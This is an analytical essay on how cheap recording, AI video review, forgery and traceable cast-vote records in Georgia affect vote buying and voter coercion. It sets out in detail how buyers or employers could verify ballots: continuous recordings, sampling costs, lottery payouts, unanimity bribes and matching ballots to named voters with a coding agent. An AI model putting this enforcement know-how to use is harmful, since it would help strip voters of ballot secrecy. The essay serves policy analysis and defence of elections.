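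Guerra and Justesen (2022), in *Vote buying and redistribution*, ran a laboratory election with 288 people in Nairobi, most of them from the informal settlement of Kibera. One computer-simulated candidate promised to share a pool of money equally among everyone. The other first spent part of the pool on the campaign and promised to share only what was left. In half of the sessions, that spending included offers of 25 tokens to most of the poorer participants. The candidate who spent on the campaign won 35 per cent of the vote in the sessions without bribes and 25 per cent in the sessions with them. People who accepted the money tended to support the buyer, but people who refused it or received no offer turned against the buyer.

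In some sessions Guerra and Justesen also told participants that the candidates could trace their votes. The buyer did worst in those sessions, with 22 per cent. The fall was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that exposure helped the buyer. The candidates could not punish anyone, so L was zero beyond the money already paid, and under the compliance condition checking should then achieve nothing. An AI system that revealed votes to a party unable to reward or punish voters would leave the party in the same position.

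Candidates may have reasons to pay even when the money buys few votes. Simon Chauchard, who studied a local election in Mumbai, argues that voters come to expect handouts and no candidate dares to be the only one who doesn't pay. In Kenya, Eric Kramon played people radio reports about invented candidates and varied whether the reports mentioned handouts. Mentioning handouts raised support for the candidate, particularly among the poor, apparently because listeners took them as a sign that the candidate would be generous after the election. A handout of this kind works more like advertising than a purchase, so the candidate doesn't need to check anyone's ballot.

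### Voters who think someone is watching

Justesen and colleagues think beliefs about ballot secrecy explain why some researchers find that handouts win votes and others don't. They interviewed 3,210 adults after South Africa's 2016 municipal elections, when the governing African National Congress (ANC) was the main party giving things away. About 6 per cent said a party had offered them something for their vote, most often food. On average, an offer from the ANC made no statistically reliable difference to whether someone voted for it.

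Justesen and colleagues also asked how likely it was that powerful people could find out how the respondent had voted. Among people who thought this very unlikely, an offer still made no difference. Among people who thought it very likely, those with an ANC offer were 18 percentage points more likely to vote for the party. The researchers doubt that the ANC could see many ballots, because South Africa's electoral commission is fairly independent and works fairly well. They think voters' belief that their choice could be found out was enough for the offers to work.

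However, only 272 people answered "very likely". If offers reached every group equally often, about 16 of them had received one, so the 18-point figure depends heavily on assuming that the effect rises steadily across the five possible answers. The ANC may also have made offers to people who were already going to vote for it. The researchers adjusted for party loyalty and calculated that any hidden factor would have to be much more influential than everything they had measured to explain the result away. That makes selection less of a concern, but the number of doubters is still small.

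The offer of a bribe may itself make voters doubt that their ballots are secret. In *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, Ascencio and Chang describe a game between one candidate and one voter. The candidate is either strong, meaning able to see votes and punish people, or weak. The candidate knows which, but the voter knows only the odds. The candidate decides whether to pay a bribe, and the voter then votes for the candidate, votes for the rival or stays home. A voter who takes a strong candidate's money and doesn't vote for that candidate is punished.

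This game can settle into a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which strong candidates pay and weak ones don't. A voter who receives an offer therefore concludes that the candidate can see the ballot, and obeys as long as the punishment exceeds the value of voting sincerely. The pattern can hold even if voters start out thinking that strong candidates are extremely rare, since on this logic only a strong candidate would bother to pay.

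In Ascencio and Chang's game, weak and strong candidates pay the same bribe and gain the same from an obedient voter, so a weak candidate will refrain from bluffing only if the bribe costs exactly what the vote is worth. This holds in their laboratory version, where a bribe cost 40 tokens and winning over an opposing voter raised the chance of a 200-token prize from 40 to 60 per cent, an expected gain of 40 tokens. Where bribes cost less than the vote is worth, weak candidates should make offers too, and voters could then infer little from receiving one.

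The experiments show that people do infer from an offer that a broker can find out their vote. In Mexico, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 people to imagine an election and judge how likely it was that a party's broker could find out how they voted. Half read that the broker had offered them goods, and half read that he had not. The share who answered "not likely at all" was 40.5 per cent without an offer and 34 per cent with one, while "very likely" rose from 11.8 to 16.3 per cent. These shifts are modest. Even among those who read of no offer, about 60 per cent thought there was at least a little chance that the broker could find out.

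Seventy students at New York University Abu Dhabi then played the game for money, with a 40 per cent chance that any candidate was strong. Among those who answered, 83 per cent thought a candidate who had made an offer could monitor votes, compared with 10 per cent for a candidate who had made none. Receiving an offer raised the estimated chance of voting for the buyer from 6 to 63 per cent.

Belief explains only part of that rise. An offer raised support for the buyer by 51 points among students whose view of the candidate did not change, and by 78 points among those whose view changed completely. A change of belief therefore accounts for about 27 points, roughly a third of the larger effect. The rest could come from obligation, or from students who assumed throughout that the candidate was watching. Four in ten candidates really could punish disobedience, so the students were right to worry,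 and the experiment is a weaker guide to places where parties cannot see how people vote.

Doubts about secrecy are also common where vote buying is rare. In the United States, *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2012) found that 25 per cent of people did not believe their choices stayed secret, and that social pressures seemed to affect those people's votes more. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of more detailed questions in a December 2010 survey. Thirty-six per cent of respondents thought that politicians, union officials or employers could find out their vote without much difficulty. Among in-person voters, 6 per cent remembered writing their name on the ballot, and 11 per cent thought it carried other identifying information.

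These figures come from ordinary confusion about how elections work, which no party was trying to cause. But Karen Ferree and James Long, who studied Ghana, argue that politicians deliberately encourage doubts about ballot secrecy so that their handouts will work. They estimate that a quarter of voters in four African countries have such doubts, according to Murugesan and Tyran.

### What cheap checking would change

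Almost all of this research was done before 2020, when people had to do any checking themselves, so how it applies to AI depends on which explanation is right.

If brokers rely on social ties, cheap checking would change how much parties pay and whom they pay. In the repeated bargain with $20 payments, a party that catches one cheat in ten can hold voters who value sincere voting at up to about $6. Catching every cheat raises that limit to $16. More people would be worth paying, and a checked vote would be worth more to the party than an unchecked promise, so bribes should rise, the reverse of what happened in Britain after 1872. Parties could also buy votes from strangers in cities, where no broker knows the family. The pattern Rueda found in Colombia offers a way to test this. If machines took over checking individual votes, vote buying should spread to large polling stations and its link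 with station size should weaken.

If parties mostly buy turnout, checking ballots would not make their current payments more effective. They could still have reason to use AI monitoring, though. Gans-Morse and colleagues treat turnout buying as partly a response to secrecy, and in the $100 example a party that could see ballots again would gain eight net votes instead of four. Parties that buy turnout today could well be the quickest to return to vote buying, since they already have the brokers and the money.

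AI monitoring would add the least where recipients feel obliged to vote as paid, because a broker who can identify these people gets reliable votes without watching them. It would matter more for people who now take the money and vote as they like, who seem to have been numerous in Uganda and Benin. But it would change their votes only if the party could also penalize them for disobeying.

Where people comply because they believe their votes can be checked, a party might not need any AI system. It could spread the story that its software can match ballots to faces while handing out money as before. If the South African estimate is right, and the rumour moved ten of every hundred recipients from thinking exposure very unlikely to thinking it very likely, the party would gain about two votes. That gain is small, but the rumour costs almost nothing, and the gain would be larger where the party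 can threaten jobs or housing.

Such a bluff is also hard for voters to expose. In Ascencio and Chang's laboratory game, voters who took the bribe and obeyed were never punished, whichever kind of candidate had paid them, so they could not learn whether anyone had been watching. Only voters who disobeyed and went unpunished had reason to doubt that they were being watched, and in a real village they might prefer to keep quiet about it.

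Election officials can tell voters how their ballots are kept secret. Before the 2010 general election, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered Americans letters explaining how the law and the voting process protect ballot secrecy (*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*). The letters raised turnout among people with no record of voting, who also tend to have the most doubts about secrecy, but made no apparent difference to people who had voted before. The study measured turnout, so it is unclear whether such a letter would help someone refuse a bribe or defy an employer. Officials also can't honestly promise that nobody can find out how a person voted unless voters leave the booth without proof, and most voters now carry a camera that could record their ballot.

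## Voters who record their own ballots

A voter with a phone can record the proof of their vote that the secret ballot is meant to prevent. This is the most direct evidence for the third premise, that AI monitoring restores buyers' and coercers' ability to check votes, but the camera contributes more to that ability than AI does. AI matters for reviewing the footage and for faking it.

### One unbroken recording

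In 2006, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote about phone cameras in polling booths on Princeton CITP's blog and linked to a video shot in 2004. Felten calls ballot secrecy strong if voters cannot waive it and weak if they can. A camera makes strong secrecy weak, and the booth makes this easier because the screen that hides the ballot also hides the voter photographing it.

A still photograph of a marked ballot is weak proof of a vote, though, because the voter may not have cast that ballot. In Brazil, for example, polling stations use paper ballots when voting machines fail, and the rules of the Superior Electoral Court, TSE (2026), let a voter who spoils a ballot hand it in and ask for another. A voter told how to vote could mark the first ballot as instructed, photograph it, call it a mistake and vote differently on the replacement.

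In *Rethinking Voter Coercion*, Benaloh describes a recording that prevents this trick. The voter wears a hidden camera and first stands in front of a mirror, perhaps in a bathroom near the polling station, so that the footage shows who is wearing it. The voter then walks in, votes and leaves without stopping the camera, so the footage links that person to the ballot as it goes into the box. The coercer needs nobody inside the polling station. If the camera keeps running until the polls close, the footage also rules out a later replacement vote in places that allow one.

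Benaloh gives two reasons why reviewing the footage wouldn't take a coercer much work. The coercer can play it back far faster than real time, and a 1 in 100 random check is enough to deter a worker who might lose a job.

The coercer has to give the order before the election. Benaloh expects that voters who are not under pressure will switch off their cameras when officials ask, so they will have nothing to hand over later. A buyer also has little reason to pay for a vote that has already been cast. Benaloh treated accidental recordings as a minor possibility in 2013. So far this is conjecture, but they would matter more if many people wore glasses that recorded all day, because an employer could ask for election-day footage afterwards, and a worker who had deleted it would look guilty.

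Benaloh suggests that large-scale coercion may now be harder by post than at polling stations, although experts usually regard postal voting as the easier target. A coercer who wants postal votes in bulk would probably have to collect the paper ballots and signed envelopes by hand, whereas voters can send polling-station videos as files. A video of a postal vote is also weaker evidence, because voters can often obtain more than one postal ballot.

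Benaloh advises designers to stop requiring elaborate steps of voters when those steps block only ways of proving a vote that are harder than pressing a record button. He says designers should still tell voters to switch off recorders and should never issue a take-home receipt that reveals a choice. He argues only that enforcement through recording is feasible. He cites the prices of camera glasses but no cases of anyone using them to enforce a vote, and he assumes that officials cannot keep cameras out. Recording also needs the voter's cooperation, unlike the matching of ballot records to named voters in Georgia.

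### What machine review adds

If 10,000 voters each hand over a half-hour recording, that makes 5,000 hours of video. Counting the files takes almost no effort and identifies anyone who sent none. But someone has to watch the footage, because a voter could send a useless file, such as one that cuts out just before the ballot goes into the box.

Google's 2025 list price for its Gemini 2.5 Flash model shows roughly what it would cost to review the recordings with software. Video input cost $0.30 per million tokens, the units in which AI companies bill, and the model used about 260 tokens for each second of silent video, sampled at one frame a second. An hour of video therefore cost about 28 cents. The table compares this with the cost of a clerk who earns $15 an hour and watches at normal speed. It assumes that both the software and the clerk catch every cheat in the recordings they review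 and never accuse a voter who obeyed.

| Share reviewed | Hours of video | Expected loss from cheating on a $20 bribe | Expected loss from defying a $10,000 threat | Cost of clerks | Cost of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | $0.20 | $100 | $750 | $14 |
| 25% | 1,250 | $5 | $2,500 | $18,750 | $350 |
| 100% | 5,000 | $20 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $1,400 |

The 1 per cent sample is enough for the employer, but the party has to review a quarter of the recordings before a voter who values voting sincerely at $5 will comply. If the party reviewed them all, anyone who values voting sincerely at up to $20 would comply.

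Software can review every recording for about 14 cents each. Even at ten times that price, the total would be $14,000, compared with $200,000 in bribes. But clerks were never very expensive either, since paying them to watch a quarter of the footage costs less than a tenth of what the party spends on bribes, and even less at Benaloh's higher playback speeds. So the cost of watching can't be the main thing that stopped parties from buying votes this way.

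The software's bigger advantage may be that fewer people would know about the scheme. Five thousand hours is a week's work for 125 clerks, any of whom could go to the police or a newspaper, while one person could run the software. This would matter most where the authorities investigate vote buying, and least where party agents already buy votes in front of election monitors.

Software also makes mistakes. A model that looks at one frame a second could miss a cut in the video or a quick swap of papers. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the voters who obeyed. The detection gap is then 0.8, so with a $20 bribe a voter who obeys can still expect $16 more on average than one who cheats, which is enough of an incentive for most purposes. An employer who sacked people on the same evidence would lose a tenth of the staff who had obeyed, and would surely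 want a person to check first.

A party could also enforce small bribes without software by turning them into a lottery. Instead of paying each voter $20, it would offer each a 1 in 100 chance of $2,000 and watch only the winners' recordings. For 10,000 voters, the bribes would still cost $200,000 on average, and the review would take about 50 hours. A voter who obeyed would get $20 on average, while one who cheated would get nothing. This scheme is hypothetical, and its obvious weakness is that voters would have to accept a gamble in place of cash and trust a lawbreaking party to hold an honest draw. It does show that reviewing every recording is more a convenience for the buyer than a necessity.

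### Keeping cameras out

Many election authorities respond by banning phones from the booth. Three recent cases show what this involves.

On 5 August 2025, four weeks before a general election, a majority of Guyana's elections commission voted not to make voters hand over their phones. According to Kaieteur News (2025), the opposition-appointed commissioner Vincent Alexander cited a rumour that people were being paid to vote for particular parties and would photograph their ballots as proof. Other commissioners objected that staff would need training and would have more work. Two weeks later, after criticism from opposition parties, trade unionists and the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, the commission unanimously reversed its decision.

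Village Voice News' *GECOM Bans Cell Phones in Polling Stations Amid Backlash, Vote-Selling Concerns* (2025) reproduces Guyana's new polling-station rules. Voters had to switch off their phones and leave them on a desk beside the voting compartment, and the presiding officer kept their identity documents until they had voted. Officials placed the compartments so that staff and party agents could see anyone trying to take a photograph, and were to report any such voter to the police. Selling a vote carries a fine of 65,000 Guyanese dollars, roughly US$310, and six months in prison.

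To stop voters from recording their ballots, the commission asked people, including agents of the parties that might be buying votes, to watch voters in the booth. It promised that this would respect voters' privacy.

Security forces voted early, on 22 August, three days after the commission announced a ban on phones in polling booths. Village Voice News' *Voters Caught Violating Cell Phone Ban in Polling Booths* (2025) reports that a service member photographed a ballot marked for the governing People's Progressive Party. On election day, 1 September, a photograph of another ballot marked for that party appeared on Facebook. The police had made no public statement about either incident by then. The report links the photographs to allegations that supporters had to prove their votes in return for favours such as government contracts. The photographs show that some voters broke the ban, but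 not how often this happened or whether anyone was paid. A ballot posted on Facebook might come from a proud supporter, since a voter selling one would probably send the picture privately to a broker, where no journalist would see it.

Barbados tightened its rules on the eve of its February 2026 election. According to Barbados Today's *Elections authorities shift voting booth position*, the authorities banned smartphones, smartwatches and smart pens, and turned the booths so that voters stood with their backs to the presiding officer, which would give officers a limited view of people voting for the first time. The voter's body hides the ballot, but an officer may still notice a raised phone. Barbados also had one of the few reported arrests for photographing a ballot. During the 2013 election, police arrested a voter accused of photographing a marked ballot, after allegations that some people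 were paying for proof.

Brazil's rules are the most detailed, but news reports differ on whether they name smart glasses. *Eleição 2026* (Vieira, 2026) says the electoral court decided to make clearer that voters could not use them in the booth. Imirante's *Óculos inteligentes são proibidos na cabine de votação* (2026) says the court does not name them but that officials may bar them. The text of the resolution signed in March 2026 supports Imirante. Article 137 lists mobile phones, cameras, camcorders and radio equipment, and then any other instrument that could compromise the secrecy of the vote, even when switched off. It defines such an instrument as anything that makes it possible, directly or indirectly, to record, transmit or disclose the voter's choice, which plainly includes camera glasses. Correio do Povo's *Novas tecnologias levam Justiça Eleitoral a reforçar regras de votação*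 says the electoral courts are reinforcing the rules in response to new technology, which could mean new guidance on the same text.

Under the resolution, voters leave their devices where they and the poll workers can see them, and anyone who refuses cannot vote. Officials cannot keep phones out of the building because TSE also accepts digital identity documents, so people carry their phones to the desk and hand them over just before voting. Earlier rules were looser, but in August 2022 the court unanimously decided to stop voters from taking phones into the booth under any circumstances, according to Pontes, a reporter for the public news agency Agência Brasil. It did so partly because poll workers cannot enter the booth to check on a phone in someone's pocket.

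Camera glasses are harder to police than phones. Brazilian polling stations may use portable metal detectors if a judge asks for them, and these can find a phone in a pocket. But ordinary spectacles often contain metal too, and a voter who had to take them off might be unable to read the screen. Someone wearing camera glasses doesn't have to raise an arm to record, so standing behind the voter, as in Barbados, doesn't help much. Two days before the first round of voting, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE não treinou mesários para identificar óculos inteligentes* (2026) reported that the electoral court had not trained poll workers to recognise smart glasses. The research firm IDC, cited in an official letter, estimated worldwide sales at 9.6 million pairs in 2025 and projected 13.4 million for 2026. More than a billion phones are sold each year, so for now phones are the larger problem.

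### How well a ban has to work

A ban on recording ballots can help even if it doesn't stop every recording. Suppose a party pays $20 for each valid recording, and poll workers stop a share r of the voters who try to make one. A voter who obeys the party is paid with probability 1 − r, and a voter who disobeys is never paid, so the detection gap is 1 − r. For a voter who values voting sincerely at $5, the bribe fails once the gap falls below 0.25, which means poll workers have to stop more than three-quarters of the recordings. Taking phones at the desk might achieve that, but notices on the wall probably won't.

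By the same formula, an employer threatening a $10,000 job could still enforce a vote unless poll workers stopped more than 99.95 per cent of recordings. But if they stopped three-quarters of recordings, an employer who sacked everyone without a video would sack three-quarters of the staff who had obeyed. Few employers would do that, so most would have to accept "the poll workers took my phone" as an excuse, which workers who had voted freely could also use. A strictly enforced ban therefore protects coerced voters better than the formula suggests, as long as employers know how strictly it is enforced.

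Fines deter willing sellers more easily than coerced voters. A voter who values their vote at $5 gains $15 by selling it for $20, and a fine of US$310 wipes out that gain if the chance of paying it is above about one in twenty. Nothing in the reports from Guyana or Barbados suggests that the chance is anywhere near that high. A worker facing the loss of a $10,000 job would record the ballot anyway, and if caught would be fined as well as losing a free vote. Felten warned in 2006 that pretending to enforce strong secrecy is a recipe for bad policy. A ban that poll workers apply loosely has that problem, because a coercer can fairly say that other people managed to send their videos.

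American states disagree about whether voters should be allowed to photograph their ballots. In 2014, New Hampshire made it an offence to share a photograph of one's marked ballot, including on social media. In *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016), a federal appeals court struck that law down as a breach of free speech, partly because the state could not point to any recent vote buying that such photographs had helped. California legalised ballot selfies the same year. But a federal judge in Manhattan declined to suspend New York's ban shortly before the 2016 election. That ban dates from 1890, the year New York adopted the secret ballot, and the judge reasoned that the lack of recent bribery could mean the law was working.

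The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of cases, and that lack alone can't show which was right. New Hampshire's law also targeted the wrong behaviour. It punished people who showed their ballots to the public, but a vote seller needs to show a ballot only to the buyer. Legal selfies have a drawback even where nobody is selling a vote, because a worker whose boss asks for a ballot photograph can no longer answer that taking one is a crime.

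### Forged recordings

AI could also weaken recordings as proof. Anyone with an image generator can now make a convincing photograph of a ballot marked for any candidate. If the fakes are good enough, a voter can take the bribe, send a fake and vote freely. Buyers will then learn that a photograph doesn't prove how someone voted, and AI would have made the secret ballot stronger.

In 2006 Felten thought fake videos were probably possible but risky for the person sending one, asking "will you bet your job that your fake video won't be detected?" Under the compliance condition, the strength of this deterrent depends on the stakes and on the detection gap s − f, where s is the share of fakes the enforcer rejects and f is the share of genuine recordings wrongly rejected. Suppose software rejects 10 per cent of fakes and 1 per cent of genuine videos. Sending a fake then adds $900 to the expected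 loss of a worker with a $10,000 job at stake, who will probably obey. Someone offered a $20 bribe risks only $1.80 and will send the fake.

Forging ballot recordings is most useful against small bribes, and cheap machine review is most useful for enforcing them. These effects may largely cancel out for vote buying, depending on whether forgeries can get past detectors at the time. Neither makes much difference when an employer can make a severe threat.

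A party could simply bluff that its software catches every fake, since voters have no safe way to test the claim.

A buyer can also ask for something harder to fake than a photograph. A fake half-hour video would have to match the real polling station, including its furniture and the people in the queue. A party with hundreds of recordings from the same building could use software to compare them, and a fake might stand out because it showed the wrong person ahead in the line. The party could also demand a live video call or lend the voter a camera. These responses are conjecture, as is the claim that forgery will make ballot photographs useless as proof. In Ekiti, party agents looked at the marked ballot itself, so a faked image would not have deceived them.

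### Signed images

Camera makers have begun to add technology that could make photographs trustworthy again. A camera with it holds a secret cryptographic key in a protected chip. When someone takes a picture, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs it with the key. Anyone can then use the maker's published certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine camera, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Leica sold a camera with this feature in 2023, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

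A camera's signature is meant to help journalists and the public tell real photographs from generated ones, but a vote buyer could also use it to check that a picture of a ballot is real. A voter could still cheat by photographing a fake ballot on a high-quality screen or print, because the signature proves only that the camera captured the scene. Like any other still photograph, a signed one also doesn't prove that the voter cast the ballot it shows. A signed continuous video would be much stronger evidence.

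It is unclear whether buyers will ever demand signed images. If they do, a voter who wants to send a fake can say that their phone doesn't sign pictures, which is usually true for now. This excuse will become less believable as signing becomes standard on cheap phones.

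## Matching voters to ballots and predicting votes from data

A voter who refuses to film a ballot still leaves traces. A buyer or coercer could use them to link a counted ballot to the voter, or to predict the vote from facts such as the voter's age, address, purchases and friends. Neither method needs the voter's help. But only the first depends on what the voter did in the booth, and that dependence largely determines whether a method can enforce a bribe or a threat.

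### Georgia's May 2026 primary

In-person voters in Georgia make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. For each ballot, the scanner stores an image and a cast-vote record, which lists the choices without the voter's name. Georgia has treated these records as public so that anyone can check the count. To hide the order in which people voted, the scanner gives each record a number that is supposed to look random.

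In October 2022 a team that included J. Alex Halderman, a voting-technology specialist at the University of Michigan, reported that some scanners made by Dominion Voting Systems generated the number with a fixed formula rather than at random. Anyone who worked out the formula could put the records back in the order the ballots were cast, as was possible with Germany's small urns in the 1870s. The flaw does not let anyone change votes, according to *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026).

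Max Springer described exploiting the flaw with a coding agent, an AI model that writes a program, runs it and revises it until it works, in the August 2026 blog post *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*. Springer has a doctorate in applied mathematics, is not a security researcher and had never been to Georgia. The agent, which cost $20 to access, never refused and turned the 2022 research into working software within a few hours, using only public records.

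Springer examined 139 of Georgia's 159 counties. In 114 of them, the agent could recover the order of 1.52 million in-person ballots, or 98.9 per cent of the in-person ballots in those counties, but the order alone does not identify the voters.

The agent could match a few ballots to named voters using the counties' public lists of early voters. Voters in a Georgia primary choose one party's ballot, so if only one person in a precinct voted early with a Democratic ballot on a particular day, that ballot must be theirs. Such matches identified the ballots of about 1 per cent of the early in-person voters in the analysis. Where three people had chosen Democratic ballots, the agent could narrow each person's ballot down to one of three.

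To separate people within these groups, Springer obtained check-in records and scanner logs for individual voting locations. In Heard County, one of Georgia's smallest, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters to a specific ballot and placed the rest within a single swap. Springer reports the same result for all 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reports that more than 2,200 people in the two counties were identified "with fair certainty", which would be nearly nine in ten of these 2,510 voters.

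### Whether the matches are right

Springer did not check the matches against known votes. One commenter on Springer's post argued that nobody could do so without exposing a voter, although volunteers who revealed their own ballots would provide a test. The commenter also pointed out that people do not scan their ballots in the order they sign in, because some take longer to vote. Someone who signs in and leaves without voting could shift every later match by one. Gabriel Sterling, who runs special projects for Georgia's secretary of state, told the AJC that pairing a voter with a ballot still involves a fair amount of guessing.

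Some of these errors would show up in primary election data. If a Democrat's check-in lines up with a Republican ballot, the two sequences are out of step, and software can look for where the error began. This check is mostly unavailable in November, when ballots do not differ by party. A poll watcher or security camera could instead record the order in which voters use the scanner, and then the check-in list would not be needed.

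Springer's statement that ballot secrecy is "entirely lost" in some counties is therefore stronger than the evidence. But an enforcer can manage with much less than certainty. Let m be the chance that a match is right. When it is wrong, the enforcer is looking at somebody else's ballot, and the chance s that this ballot goes against the enforcer's orders is the same whether or not the voter obeyed. So

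q = m + (1 − m)s and f = (1 − m)s, which gives q − f = m

The detection gap equals the accuracy of the match. If 60% of matches are right, the gap is 0.6, more than twice what a party needs to enforce a $20 bribe with a voter who values sincere voting at $5. At that accuracy, if half of the other ballots go against the party, it would wrongly refuse to pay a fifth of the voters who complied.

Sterling also argued, according to Brumback, that anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes would find mail ballots easier. This is hard to dispute for vote buying, since a voter can fill in a mail ballot in front of the broker without anyone analysing records. The argument is weaker for coercion. As Benaloh noted, coercing postal votes in bulk would probably mean collecting them by hand, whereas an employer who can match records only has to announce before the election that it will check how employees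 voted. Voting in person would no longer protect a worker from such an employer.

### What the coding agent contributed

Springer estimates that a trained programmer would once have needed weeks or months to turn a paper like this into working code, and the agent removed most of that work. AI did not discover the flaw or create the public records. Another commenter estimated that the original discovery took 12 person-weeks with access to the machine, and complained that Springer was relying on all of it. That is true, but anyone could have relied on it after 2022.

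A national party could have paid a programmer to do this matching in 2022. The larger change is for people who could not, such as a county politician, a small employer or a suspicious spouse. Jeanne Dufort, who chairs the Democratic committee in Morgan County, says she repeated the matching in one rural county within a few hours, with no technical training. She did it to warn people. Her account appears in *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), an email from Coalition for Good Governance, a campaign group that is pressing Georgia to fix the problem. AJC found no evidence that anyone had used the weakness to do harm.

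The Georgia result gives limited support to the third premise, that AI monitoring restores the check, because it depended on a particular flaw, statewide use of the affected scanners, and a law that opened the records. Springer counts 21 states with affected scanners. But Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a group that works on election technology, told Brumback that many jurisdictions had already updated their software and that some other states do not release the records.

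### The fix Georgia did not install

Dominion's corrected software was certified in March 2023, but Georgia, which bought its system in 2019, did not install the update statewide. Officials estimated that technicians would need months to update tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners, and that the work would cost $15 million. That is less than $4 for each of the more than 4 million ballots in a general election. Groves (2026), in *State Election Board pressures secretary of state to update voting machines*, reports that lawmakers were unwilling to spend heavily on a system they plan to replace. AJC adds that the secretary of state's office did not ask for the money in 2026.

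The state restricted the data instead. In July the office told counties to remove some of the information Springer had used. It later told them to forward requests for certain records to the office, so that it could black out the sensitive parts or refuse the request. Sterling said the office was working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records before release. Sterling expected the instructions to make matching impossible.

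The Georgia State Election Board's proposed amendment, *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy* (2026), would have ordered the secretary of state to update the software by 15 September. The board rejected it in August, partly because some members doubted that they had the authority. In late September the board approved a resolution asking the federal government to step in. Sara Tindall Ghazal, the board's only Democrat, said an update before the election "cannot be done", according to WGAU's *Georgia election board approves push for voting machine updates before midterms* (2026).

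In the last proposal, the Georgia Republican Party and the Republican National Committee asked the board to make poll workers collect the ballots and shuffle them before scanning, which would break the link between the time of a vote and its record. Thanawala (2026) reports in *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* that two Republican board members criticised the plan. Homan (2026) reports in *Unusual proposal requiring Georgia election workers to ‘shuffle’ ballots at the polls* that it went no further.

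Georgia therefore held the election of 3 November 2026 without the corrected software and relied on withholding or altering the records. More than 2.8 million people had voted early, a record for a midterm, according to AJC's *Georgia Election Day 2026* (2026).

Ten days later Dufort and two other campaigners sued VotingWorks, an organisation that receives cast-vote records from Georgia's counties to help the state audit its results. VotingWorks says it removes a ballot identifier before the files reach its server. The complaint argues that removing the identifier is often not enough to make the records untraceable, according to the Coalition for Good Governance, whose director, Marilyn Marks, is one of the plaintiffs.

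The suit points to a gap in the state's approach. Blacking out public copies doesn't stop election officials, contractors and anyone they share the originals with from seeing the full records. The Coalition lists sheriffs, tax assessors and officials who decide on benefits among those who could use the records, and these people could impose a large L. Ghazal noted that revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia. That deters publication more than private use, since an official could hold a vote against someone without mentioning it.

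Marks would prefer scanners not to record identifiers that can lead back to a voter. The computer scientist David Jefferson, commenting on Springer's post, suggested sorting the stored records by their contents, so that ballots with the same choices are grouped together. The order of the records would then not reveal when anyone voted, and the sorting method could be public. Unlike redaction, this protects voters from insiders who see only the sorted files, and the public can still check the count.

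### Small groups and unanimous precincts

Even when nobody can recover the order, published results reveal how some people voted. If every in-person voter in a precinct chose the same candidate, anyone with the list of people who voted there knows how all of them voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse call this "vote revelation" in *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023), and measured it in Maricopa County, Arizona, at the 2020 general election.

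It depends on the size of the group and how lopsided the contest is. If a group has N voters, and each supports candidate h with probability wₕ, the expected number of exposed voters is

E[R] = N × Σ wₕᴺ

The sum is the chance that everyone in the group voted the same way. It equals 1 for a group of one, so a lone voter is always exposed. In a contest split 70 to 30, the average number of exposed voters is 0.85 in a group of five, 0.28 in a group of ten, and below 0.01 in groups of 23 or more.

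Kuriwaki and colleagues counted every voter who would have at least one choice exposed across roughly 60 contests.

| What the county publishes | Voters exposed, out of 2,089,563 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals by precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every cast-vote record | 3,492 | 0.17% |

The cast-vote records expose more people because they also show the ballot style (the set of contests on a ballot), which splits voters into smaller groups. Nearly half of the exposed voters had cast provisional ballots, which officials offer when, for example, a voter's name is missing from the list, though these were only 0.3 per cent of all ballots. Arizona also has many federal-only ballots, for voters who have not shown proof of citizenship, and these account for much of the rest of the exposed voters. A county could protect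 most of the exposed voters by reporting provisional and federal-only ballots in larger groups.

These figures are consistent with Springer's. Kuriwaki and colleagues set aside time stamps, which they consider a problem to fix outside election reporting, so 0.17 per cent is roughly what remains exposed once the order of the ballots is hidden. They also expect primaries to expose more people than general elections, since fewer people vote in each precinct. That fits the 1 per cent of early voters whom Springer identified before using any logs.

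A buyer can also enforce a bargain in a small group without identifying anyone's ballot. For example, a party could bribe all ten members of a group and pay only if the published result is unanimous. A voter who disobeys is never paid, while one who obeys is paid if the other nine also obey. The detection gap is the chance that all nine do so, which is 0.63 if each is 95 per cent reliable. This is a stricter version of the method that Rueda attributes to Colombian brokers, and it stops working if officials merge small groups before publishing results.

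### Why an accurate prediction may enforce nothing

Kuriwaki and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and identification with a group of twenty mail voters, nineteen of whom chose Trump and one Biden. An analyst who knows only these totals would give each member a 95 per cent chance of having voted for Trump. Guessing Trump for everyone would be right for nineteen people and wrong for the one person whom someone enforcing a Trump vote would want to catch. If that person had also voted for Trump, the estimate would have been only five percentage points higher.

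A profile built from personal data is even less useful, because it doesn't depend on how the person actually votes. Suppose software predicts people's votes from their age, neighbourhood, shopping and online contacts, and is right nine times in ten. It predicts that a certain voter supports the opposition. A party offers this voter $20 to switch, then runs the software again after the election. The prediction is still "opposition", because the voter's age, neighbourhood and friends have not changed. If the party refuses to pay on that basis, it refuses whether or not the voter switched, so q equals f and the bribe gives the voter no reason to comply.

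Raising the accuracy of vote predictions to 99 per cent would not help enforcement. Accuracy measures how often the predictions are right across many people who vote as they please, while the detection gap compares what happens to the same person after obeying and after disobeying. A bribe that works also makes the prediction wrong, because it leads someone to vote differently from how their data suggests.

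Profiles do help a party decide whom to approach. Sterling told Brumback that campaigns would probably find it cheaper to contact more people who fit a certain profile than to trace ballots. A party that buys turnout or abstention can also choose its targets by profile, then check who voted in the public voter file, which is available in almost every American state. Its brokers therefore need neither the ballot nor much knowledge of the neighbourhood.

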